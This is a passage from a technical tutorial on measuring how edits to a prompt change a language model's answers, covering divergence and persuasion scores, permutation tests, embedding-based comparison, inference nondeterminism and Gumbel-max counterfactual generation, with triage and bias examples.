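Yang and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how often each measure detects an effect of known size. They started with the two Llama models' real log-odds on the 100 MedPerturb records and three triage questions. They added random noise to one copy of these log-odds to simulate the effect of a paraphrase. They then added noise of the same size to another copy, plus a further random shift to simulate the effect of the edit. They repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of noise and effect size.

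With the smaller model, KL and JSD detected moderate effects almost every time on the question of whether the patient should come in. The flip rate, mutual information and phi detected them about 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate expected when there is no effect. On the question about tests and referrals, where 99 of the 100 original answers were yes, mutual information and phi detected no effects of any size. The divergences' sensitivity did not come from more false alarms. With no effect present and some noise, the false alarm rate averaged 4.3% across the measures.

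The simulation somewhat favors the divergences. The program computed them from exact probabilities, but for the other measures it drew a random yes or no for each prompt, which added sampling noise. Much of the divergences' advantage therefore comes from having the probabilities. The simulated shifts were also as likely to raise the log-odds as to lower them, so a signed regression would have shown no effect.

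Yang and colleagues used Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, to study a real effect with a consistent direction. They took 4,472 biographies, split equally among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and asked two Qwen3 models to choose between "Professor" and "Nurse". They then swapped the gender in each biography and compared the result with a matched paraphrase.

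For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the gender swap flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. With so many biographies, this difference was statistically significant, but it is small enough that a reader could easily conclude the model is practically unbiased. The average JSD exceeded the baseline by 0.005, which is hard to interpret. The regression coefficient was −0.49, so rewriting a biography as a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. The smaller model's coefficient was −0.52.

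On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.093), while the JSD and the regression still detected the effect easily. The regression gave nearly the same coefficients when the control was an irrelevant fixed sentence instead of the paraphrase.

When the model is undecided about a biography, a shift of half a unit of log-odds lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the model was almost certain about most biographies. At log-odds of 15, the same shift raises the probability of "nurse" from about three in ten million to five in ten million. The experiment is good evidence that the models associate professors with men, and that this association rarely decides the answer when the biography makes the profession obvious. The same shift could change many decisions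 in a task with many borderline cases, such as screening applicants with similar records.

Yang and colleagues used the same regression on Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain, to test whether a patient's race affects the model's decision to treat. Only one of the 12 combinations of model, racial comparison and control showed a significant effect. That effect was in GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and it was no longer significant when they used a matched paraphrase instead of a fixed sentence as the control. The nonsignificant results are weaker evidence of no effect than they may appear. The p-values for the smaller Qwen3 model imply a standard error of about 0.35 log-odds units, so the test would probably have missed an effect as large as the one in the biographies.

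### Persuasion and susceptibility

Often the part of the prompt under study is a supporting text, such as a retrieved document placed before the question. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced two measures for this case. Write c for the supporting text, or context, q for the question and A for the answer. The persuasion score of a context is

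ψ(c, q) = KL(P(A | c, q) ‖ P(A | q)).

The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over contexts:

χ(q) = Σ P(c) ψ(c, q) = I(C; A | q) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I(C; A | q) is the conditional mutual information between context and answer. It measures how much knowing which context the model received reduces uncertainty about the answer. High mutual information between contexts and answers means that the context matters a great deal, whereas high mutual information between original and edited answers means that the edit mattered little.

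To test these scores, Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as "capital of" and "official language of", from YAGO, a large database of facts. For each relation, they collected 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They also wrote 600 contexts per relation. A third stated an answer plainly, a third stated it assertively ("definitely") and a third denied it. Each relation had two open questions ("What is the capital of …?") and two closed (yes-or-no) questions. They ran the tests on six models from Pythia, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

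If the persuasion score measures persuasion, contexts that lead the model to adopt their answer should score higher than contexts that leave its original answer in place. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Du and colleagues found a significant difference in this direction for 59% of the open queries but only 34% of the closed ones. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the model's original answer to every closed query was yes. A context that makes yes more probable changes the distribution, and so raises the persuasion score, even though the answer stays the same. The score is therefore better understood as a measure of how much a context changes the answer distribution than of how far the model comes to agree with the context.

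Other results were closer to expectations. With every model tested, contexts that mentioned the entity in the question scored higher than contexts that didn't for at least 95% of the open queries. Real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open queries and 61 of the closed ones, which suggests that context influences a model less when the model has prior knowledge of the entity.

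### Why the choice of contexts matters

A susceptibility score depends on the collection of contexts as well as the question. Suppose a triage model is given one of two documents. It answers "see a doctor" with probability 0.9 when given a clinical guideline and 0.1 when given a leaflet on home care. If the two documents are equally common, the susceptibility is 0.37 nats. If the guideline appears 99 times in 100, the susceptibility is 0.017 nats, although the model, question and documents are the same.

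In the experiment by Du and colleagues, only six of the 600 contexts for a relation mentioned any given entity, so their susceptibility scores mostly reflect how much irrelevant statements disturb the answer. They acknowledge that their contexts may not represent every application. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) supports this concern by citing later work in which assertive wording had almost no correlation with how much models used real documents, even though it made contexts more persuasive in controlled tests.

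The average persuasion score also depends on the reference distribution. It equals the mutual information only if P(A | q) is the average of the model's answers over all the contexts, which is how Du and colleagues define it. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the score as a comparison of the answers before and after adding the context. If the triage model's probability is 0.9 with no document, the guideline scores 0 and the leaflet 1.76 nats under this description, for an average of 0.88 rather than 0.37. If every document lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the average change from the bare question would be 1.76 nats, but the mutual information would be zero because it wouldn't matter which document the model received. An experimenter should use the bare question as the reference to measure the effect of adding a document, and the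 average to measure how much the choice of document matters.

### A faster approximation

Estimating susceptibility by sampling requires a separate run of the model for every context. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, replace these runs with a calculation on the question alone. A model converts its input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and they treat an added context as a nudge δ to the question's vector. For a small nudge,

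KL ≈ ½ δᵀ J δ,

where J is the Fisher information matrix. It describes how quickly the answer distribution changes as the vector moves in each direction. If the nudges average out to zero and are equally spread in all directions, the average divergence is proportional to the sum of the diagonal entries of J. Liu and colleagues call this sum the Fisher susceptibility.

The fast score is about 70 times faster to compute than an estimate from 256 contexts. For 48,800 questions and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it took 20 minutes, while an estimate from 128 contexts took ten hours. It is faster because it uses no contexts. Liu and colleagues say their assumption about the nudges has no theoretical justification and rely on experiments to support it. Across 14 models, the rank correlation between the fast and sampled scores was between 0.37 and 0.78 for open questions and between 0.18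 and 0.47 for closed ones. The fast score also showed no difference between real and invented entities, whereas the sampled score showed a small but consistent one. The fast score may be useful for ranking many open questions, but it is a poor substitute for measuring how particular documents affect a yes-or-no decision.

### Later uses and a signed version

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) has one model argue with another and scores the argument by the JSD between the listener's answers before and after hearing it. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), Kumar, Flint and colleagues asked five models to fill in "she" or "he" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." They then added an earlier sentence with a pronoun for the customer, which gives no information about the mechanic's gender. In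 four of the models, this changed the answers more than an unrelated sentence without pronouns did, as measured by KL divergence.

Some systems also compute a divergence while generating text. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities with and without a retrieved passage and treats a low JSD as a sign that the passage makes no difference at that step. But a large divergence doesn't mean the passage is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examined a method that gives a passage more weight the further it moves the model's answer. For wrong passages, the average JSD was 0.345 nats when the model would have answered correctly without the passage and 0.343 when it would not have.

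Nguyen and colleagues supply the missing direction with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context moves the answers toward a chosen target. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into another. The experimenter sets the distance between any two answers. In the simplest version, the score is the change in the target's probability, so if the target is "no", the triage edit scores +0.10. For ratings from 0 to 9, the distance can be the difference between two ratings divided by 9. With 9 as the target, a review that moves a film from 1 to 7 then scores 0.67, and one that moves it from 1 to 3 scores 0.22. KL divergence doesn't account for how far apart the ratings are.

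In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5 models ten reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, and varied the position of the negative one. As measured by the score, the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, but this difference was not visible in the models' most likely ratings. In another experiment, they added technical definitions to a prompt that asked for the political position of sentences from British party manifestos. The average shift toward the experts' ratings was tiny, 0.011 for social and 0.016 for economic sentences, but the shifts for individual sentences varied widely. Because the score is signed, shifts in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so their spread or a divergence is also worth reporting.

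### When an API hides the probabilities

Probability-based measures work only if the experimenter can see the probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working connections to models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and only 164 of them (23%) returned probabilities. Most connections that return them do so for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

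A short list of the model's most probable next tokens is usually enough for a yes-or-no question, but the experimenter should check how much of the total probability it covers. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all valid answers in the top five and marks a result as only partly observed if they total less than 0.90. If a model writes a two-digit number one digit at a time, the paper calculates the number's probability by multiplying the probability of the first digit by that of the second given the first.

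An answer missing from the list still needs a probability. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) assigns it about three in ten million. This choice can largely determine the KL divergence. Suppose "no" has a probability of 0.05 under the original prompt and is missing from the list under the edited one. Filling in three in ten million gives a KL divergence of 0.55 nats, while filling in one in a thousand gives 0.15. The JSD changes much less, from 0.025 to 0.022 bits, so it is the safer choice with truncated lists.

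If the service returns no probabilities, the experimenter can send each prompt many times and count how often each answer appears. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) also recommends this when a service rescales the listed probabilities or when they don't match how often the answers appear. It puts a Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for a proportion, on each count. For example, if "no" never appears in 100 replies, its probability could still be as high as 3%.

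A few samples per prompt can be enough to rank many probabilities fairly well. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), estimates from 16 samples had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. Measuring a small change in one probability takes more samples. Telling 0.95 from 0.85 for a single patient requires roughly a hundred replies to each version of the prompt.

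Sampling also inflates divergences. If two identical prompts each have an even chance of getting a yes, ten replies to each will produce a JSD of about 0.04 bits on average, twice the true value in the triage example. To correct for this, Yang and colleagues pool the replies to the original and edited prompts, reassign them at random to the two groups 10,000 times, and recompute the JSD each time. They count a divergence as an effect only if it is larger than nearly all of the reshuffled ones. After the gender swap, both Llama models had a JSD of about 0.02 on the question about managing at home, but this was significant only for the larger model, because its answers to an unchanged prompt varied less.

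An experimenter who compares an edit with a paraphrase should therefore draw the same number of replies for both, so that the inflation is similar. KL divergence becomes infinite whenever an answer appears under one prompt but never under the other. A signed difference in the share of "yes" answers has neither problem, and its average over many patients is accurate even with a few replies per patient.

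Counting replies is also the practical method for models that reason at length before they answer. Their first token is part of the reasoning, and the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning generated in that particular reply.

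## Testing whether longer answers have changed

Suppose the triage clinic asks its model for a paragraph of advice instead of a yes or no. The staff run the prompt once with the sentence about the patient's occupation and once without it, and the two paragraphs differ. This is even weaker evidence that the sentence affected the advice than a changed yes-or-no answer would be, because two paragraphs written for the same prompt nearly always differ too.

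*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by asking 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. The request was worded in ten ways, and each model answered each wording 100 times. The choice of prompt accounted for 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, while differences among a model's answers to the same prompt accounted for 34%. For originality, the choice of prompt accounted for 36% and differences among answers to the same prompt for 11%. Sampling noise can therefore be much larger or much smaller than the effect of the prompt, and you can't tell which from a single pair of answers.

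The clinic needs a sample of answers and a way to compare their meanings. The two full distributions over texts are too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. Comparing them would also count differences in wording that don't change the meaning. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which may have different probabilities but make the same recommendation.

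### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba and colleagues combine the two in a method they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. The experimenter draws k answers to the original prompt, y₁ to y_k, and k answers to the edited one, y′₁ to y′_k. An embedding model then converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of answers a and b is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings e(a) and e(b):

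s(a, b) = e(a) · e(b) / (‖e(a)‖ ‖e(b)‖).

The next step is to collect two sets of similarities:

P₀ = {s(yᵢ, yⱼ) : i < j},

P₁ = {s(yᵢ, y′ⱼ) : all i and j}.

P₀ contains the similarities among answers to the original prompt, which show how large the sampling noise is. P₁ contains the similarities between those answers and the answers to the edited prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, P₀ has 190 similarities and P₁ has 400. The two sets should look alike if the edit had no effect, but the similarities in P₁ will usually be lower if it changed the advice. The effect size, ω, is the JSD between the two sets, the same bounded measure used for short answers.

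As with short answers, sampling noise keeps ω above zero even when the edit has no effect. The remedy is also the same reshuffling, known as a permutation test. A program deals all 2k answers at random into two groups of k and recomputes ω, B times over, which requires no new answers from the model. If the edit had no effect, the labels "original" and "edited" are arbitrary, and the real ω should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is

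p = (1 + number of shuffles with ω at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

The added 1s count the real arrangement as one of those that chance could have produced, so p is never zero.

Suppose the staff run 999 shuffles, and in 7 of them ω is at least as large as the real value. Then p = (7 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.008. If they tested five edits, the usual threshold of 0.05 is too lenient, because five independent tests of edits with no effect would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/5 = 0.01, and the result still passes. With 100 edits the threshold would be 0.0005, and no result could pass, because the smallest p-value possible with 999 shuffles is 0.001. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also offers Holm's correction, which limits false alarms equally well and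 detects at least as many real effects.

### Why the answers are shuffled and not the similarities

The test shuffles whole answers rather than individual similarities, which keeps each answer's similarities together. The 590 similarities come from only 40 answers, with each original answer contributing to 39 of them and each edited answer to 20. If one original answer is off the subject, all 39 of its similarities fall. Shuffling the similarities individually would scatter these low values as if they had arisen separately. The shuffled sets would then look more alike than two real groups of answers do, and the p-value would usually be too small.

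The method's first version, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), made this mistake by shuffling the similarities. The paper reported that paraphrasing a question gave p-values below 0.05 in 5% of tests for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4 and 25% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A valid test would give about 5% if paraphrases had no effect. The higher figures may reflect real sensitivity to wording, but the faulty shuffling could also have produced some of them.

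Even with correct shuffling, the method can miss a large effect. Suppose half of the original answers say "see a doctor" and half say "stay at home", while all the edited answers say "see a doctor". About half of the pairs agree in both P₀ and P₁, so the two sets look almost the same even though the edit changed half of the advice. The similarities among the edited answers would reveal the change, but neither set includes them. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same approach to one word of the prompt at a time, but replaces the JSD with the energy distance, which uses those similarities.

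### A case study with assigned roles

In one of their case studies, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, first on its own and then after an instruction to act as someone in particular. They expected medical roles to leave the answers much the same and other roles to change them. These are the effect sizes for three of the models:

| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
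| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41** |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32*** | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.18 |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28** | 0.28* | 0.19 |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33** | 0.14 |

One star means p < 0.05, two mean p < 0.01 and three mean p < 0.001. The GPT models roughly matched the expectation, while Gemma's answers changed significantly only for three of the medical roles. Many of the nonsignificant ω values are around 0.2, so chance produces values of roughly that size here. With eight roles per model, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.006. GPT-4's result for the comedian passes, but GPT-3.5's results for the robot and the reviewer do not.

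The results also depend on the embedding model. The table uses OpenAI's Ada. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the GPT-3.5 tests with three other embedding models, all eight roles, including the doctor, had significant effects. The effects of the medical roles were small, between 0.02 and 0.09, while the child's were between 0.35 and 0.48. It is therefore safer to conclude that acting as a doctor changes the answers far less than acting as a child does, rather than not at all. The value of ω also does not show what changed. For example, a model acting as a comedian might give the same medical advice but add jokes.

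### How many answers to draw

Rauba and colleagues give a rule for how the number of answers per prompt should grow:

k ∝ ((z₁₋α/₍₂ₘ₎ + z₁₋β) / ω)².

Here α is the acceptable rate of false alarms, m is the number of edits, β is the acceptable chance of missing a real effect, and z_q is the value below which a share q of a standard normal distribution lies. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many answers. For an 80% chance of detecting each effect, testing five edits instead of one takes about 50% more answers.

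With enough answers, however, almost any edit to a prompt will produce a statistically significant difference. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model whether a famous statistician was great, writing his name as "RA Fisher" in one version of the question and "R.A. Fisher" in the other. They drew 168,700 answers to each version. The share of yes answers was 0.870 for one and 0.948 for the other, with a p-value of practically zero. About 210 answers to each version would usually have been enough to detect a gap that large. With 168,700, even a gap of 0.3 percentage points would usually be significant. Experimenters should therefore report the effect size beside the p-value, preferably in units that matter to users, such as the share of answers that recommend a doctor.

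Acharyya and colleagues also build the tolerance for rewording into the test. They ask the question in several equivalent ways and compute

T = minⱼ |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|,

where p̂ⱼ is the share of yes answers to paraphrase j and p̂′ is the share for the edited prompt. The edit counts as having an effect only if T exceeds a threshold, which means that its result must lie clearly apart from every paraphrase's. If the paraphrases gave shares between 0.87 and 0.95, an edit that gave 0.96 would probably not count, while one that gave 0.60 would. The drawback is that each extra paraphrase is another chance for a close match by luck, so a long list of paraphrases can hide a real effect.

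### When embeddings miss the point

The clinic cares most about whether the advice says to see a doctor. A single "not" can reverse that advice, but embeddings capture negation poorly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. One embedding model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Across a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar in meaning, the embedding models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase in about 23% of cases. In a long answer, ordinary differences in wording can also hide the small shift that a "not" causes.

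Another language model can serve as a judge instead. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested both approaches on a related task, detecting answers that contradict a source document. On a set of plausible errors written by ChatGPT, a method based on embeddings had to flag every correct answer to catch about 95% of the false ones. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught 67% of the false ones. When Sinha relaxed the embedding method to catch the same 67%, it still flagged about 78% of the correct answers.

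For the clinic, the simplest approach is to have a judge extract the decision from each paragraph without seeing which prompt produced it. The outcome is then a yes or no, and the measures for short answers apply. The permutation test still works, with the difference in the share of "see a doctor" answers in place of ω. As *Model Equality Testing* (2024) points out, what such a test can detect depends on what it compares. A test of extracted decisions won't detect that replies have become ruder or omit a warning.

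A judge's mistakes also shrink the measured effect. Suppose an edit lowers the true share of "see a doctor" answers from 60% to 40%, and the judge recognises 67% of these answers but wrongly counts 7% of the others as "see a doctor" answers. The measured shares would be 43% and 31%, a difference of 12 points instead of 20. If the edit changes how often the judge errs, for example by making the answers vaguer, the measured effect could instead be too large. The staff should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each prompt.

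### Repeated answers are not new cases

To learn about patients in general, the staff might collect 20 answers for each of 50 patients and treat them as 1,000 independent cases. This is an error known as pseudoreplication, because answers about the same patient tend to resemble each other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives the standard correction. With n answers per patient and a correlation of ρ between answers about the same patient, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

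1 + ρ(n − 1).

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), repeated answers from Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.97, so two answers to the same question were equivalent to only 1.015 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then computing the standard error from those averages. To test an edit, the staff would calculate the difference between the two versions' averages for each patient, then the standard error across the 50 differences. Extra answers per patient reduce only the sampling noise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty varies widely, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, but no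 number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, so beyond a few repeats, adding patients helps more.

A question and its paraphrases count as one independent unit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers to them, which reduces 195 listed prompts to 75 independent units.

A permutation test can also combine several patients if it shuffles answers only within each patient, just as *Don't Change My View* (2025) shuffles them only within each question in an audit for ideological bias. A significant result shows that the edit affected the answers for at least some of these patients. To estimate the average effect for other patients, the staff still need to know how much the effect varies between patients.

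### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero could avoid this repetition, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise, because it changes the behavior under study. Suppose that, at its normal temperature, a model recommends a doctor 51% of the time with one prompt and 49% of the time with another. At temperature zero, it might always recommend a doctor with the first prompt and never with the second, making a trivial difference look like a complete reversal.

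Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove the noise. Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of additions. Since the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores at different times. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the program picks, which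 then affects the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips also affect the output, and that the problem is worse in models that reason at length.

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time to process 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, has adopted this approach. Researchers who run their own models can therefore remove the variation, but users of a commercial service depend on the provider to do so.

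Differences between servers can also mislead a permutation test at any temperature. If the staff collect the original answers at night and the edited ones at noon, a change in the service between those times can look like an effect of the edit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that copies of the same model running on different software can differ enough to produce false results in such tests. The staff should send both prompts to the same service, in random order, over the same period.

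If the service is deterministic, any difference between two answers at temperature zero comes from the edit. But even an extra comma can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, so the staff would still need many patients and a paraphrase baseline to show that the content of the edit mattered.

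## Asking how one particular answer would have differed

The clinic can use the tests so far to learn what answers to the edited prompt are like in general. A patient whom the model has told to see a doctor may want to know what this particular answer would have been if the prompt had left out the patient's occupation and the random draws had stayed the same. Running the edited prompt with new random draws doesn't answer this question, because the new draws alone could change the answer.

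To hold chance fixed, an experimenter must first separate it from the rest of the calculation. In a structural causal model, each outcome is a fixed function of its causes and some random noise. For a language model, the causes of each token are the prompt and the answer so far, and the noise is the randomness used to choose among the possible next tokens.

### The Gumbel-max trick

The usual way to separate them is the Gumbel-max trick. For every token k in the vocabulary, a program draws a random number g from the Gumbel distribution, by taking a number u evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). It adds this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum:

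next token = the k that maximizes ln pₖ + gₖ.

Token k is then chosen with probability exactly pₖ. The token with the largest sum is always the one with the smallest value of e^(−g)/p, which behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1/p. A token with a probability of 0.6 has the shortest waiting time 60% of the time.

The answers therefore have the same probabilities as before, but the noise is now a list of numbers that the program can use again. Under the edited prompt, the program computes new probabilities, adds the old noise and picks the largest sum. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B:

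| Token | Noise | Original probability | Original sum | Edited probability | Edited sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.31 | 0.5 | −0.49 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.42 | 0.5 | −0.19 |

A wins under the original prompt and B under the edited one. Since the noise is the same, the edit made the difference.

De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, derive how often two prompts produce the same token when they share their noise. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, their formula simplifies to

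P(both pick k) = 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pₖ, qᵢ/qₖ).

In the clinic's first experiment, the probability of "see a doctor" was 0.62 with the sentence about occupation and 0.50 without it. If the advice depends on a single token, the formula gives a probability of 0.50 that both prompts produce "see a doctor" and 0.38 that both produce "stay at home". In the remaining 12% of runs, removing the sentence changes the advice from "see a doctor" to "stay at home". If each prompt had its own noise, the answers would differ in 50% of runs. Of every 62 patients like this one who received the advice to see a doctor, 12 (19%) would not have received it without the sentence. If the clinic has kept the noise for a particular answer, it can find out whether that patient is one of the 12.

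### Storing the noise

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a sampler that can reproduce its noise. The sampler saves the state of the random number generator at each position, which is 16 integers in one common software library, and regenerates the noise when needed. Storing the noise itself would take 20 million random numbers for an answer of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Restarting the generator from the same seed is not enough if the new run begins partway through an answer, because the draws would line up with the wrong positions.

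In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B wrote a short story about a Captain Lyra who sails to find a golden island. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. The story departed from the original after three words when the model used new noise, but when it reused the old noise, the next 28 words were identical to the original. The ending still changed. Lyra finds that she has lost everyone she loved, while Maeve gets her lost sailor back.

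They then took 2,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, changed one token in the answer to each, and regenerated the rest. They did this twice per answer, which gave 4,000 altered answers. With both models they tested, the regenerated text was closer to the original when they reused the original noise.

Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. They had Llama 3 invent census records and kept 114 people with an income above zero. The men and women had the same median income. But when the researchers changed a man's sex to female and replayed the noise, the income usually stayed the same or fell. When they changed a woman's sex to male, it usually stayed the same or rose. Changing the sex and sampling afresh could also have revealed an average effect, but replaying the noise adds a comparison for each invented person in which a new random draw can't explain a difference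 in income.

### Inferring the noise afterwards

Most existing answers were saved without the noise used to sample them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* shows how to infer noise that could have produced an observed text. At each position, the observed token must have had the largest sum of log-probability and noise. The program draws a value for that sum, then draws a smaller sum for every other token. Subtracting each token's log-probability from its sum gives the noise.

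Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so the result is a range of counterfactual answers. In the example with A and B, if we know only that A won, repeating the inference many times would give A under the edited prompt in five cases out of six and B in the rest. The procedure requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so it works only for models that the experimenter can run or inspect fully.

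The paper applies this method to changes in the model instead of the prompt. One experiment used an editing technique called MEMIT to make GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, place the Louvre in Rome. An ideal edit would leave unrelated text unchanged. To check this, the researchers had the original model continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, inferred the noise behind each continuation and replayed it in the edited model. The edited model's continuations differed from the originals by 10–15%, measured by the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

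They also replayed 75 texts that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions placed the museum in Rome, and the other 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one text, Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in Paris in 1308, but in the new version Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

Some of these differences may still be due to chance. The noise is tied to positions in the text, so if the edited answer gains one extra word, every later word is chosen with noise that the original answer used for the following word. De Mijolla and colleagues address this by tying the noise to tokens instead. Each token keeps its random number until it is chosen, then takes the next number from a list that both answers share. The program also rescales the numbers of the tokens that weren't chosen, because those numbers were probably low and reusing them unchanged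 would bias the next draw. Each answer keeps its normal probabilities, and the two answers can use the same word at slightly different places without their noise becoming mismatched.

### Why the result depends on the causal model

The Gumbel-max trick has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose token A won under the original probabilities p. With the same noise, token B can overtake it under the edited probabilities q only if

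q_B / p_B > q_A / p_A,

which means that the edit must have raised B's probability by a larger factor than A's. If A goes from 0.6 to 0.7 and B from 0.4 to 0.3, an answer that was A stays A. This fits the intuition that an edit which favors an answer should not be the reason for losing it.

Other ways of drawing tokens don't have this property. In inverse transform sampling, the program divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token in a fixed order, and makes each segment as long as the token's probability. It then draws a random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. Suppose a triage model gives "call an ambulance", "see a doctor" and "stay at home" probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and an edit changes these to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. A random number of 0.55 gives "see a doctor" before the edit and "stay at home" after it, even though the edit doubled the probability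 of "see a doctor" and raised that of "stay at home" by only a quarter. If "see a doctor" came first in the order, every patient who got that advice before the edit would still get it afterwards.

Both samplers produce every answer with the same probability under every prompt, so no experiment on the outputs can tell them apart. Yet they can imply different answers to the question of what a particular patient would have been told under another prompt, which makes that answer non-identifiable, in statistical terms. Take the patient whose probability of being told "see a doctor" is 0.62 under the first prompt and 0.50 under the second. If the first prompt produced "see a doctor", the chance that the second would have produced "stay at home" could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, depending on how the noise under one prompt relates to the noise under the other. Assuming counterfactual stability gives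 the lowest value, 19%. This assumption is enough to determine the result when there are only two possible answers, but with three or more, models that satisfy it can still give different results.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* defends its choice of Gumbel noise with a theory of decisions that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In this theory, each option has a fixed value plus independent noise, and the option with the highest total wins. The paper proves that if a language model chooses among more than two tokens this way, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. But the paper describes its appeal to Thurstone as mostly an appeal to precedent, and a theory of human judgment is weak evidence about how a server draws tokens.

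A better defense is available when the sampler is known. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses the Gumbel-max trick. If the clinic's model uses that sampler, what the patient would have heard is a fact about that program. But the provider could switch to a different sampler that leaves every probability unchanged and still changes what the patient would have heard. Someone who reports a counterfactual for a single answer should therefore name the sampler. The average effect of 0.12 is the same under all these samplers, so it can be reported without naming one.

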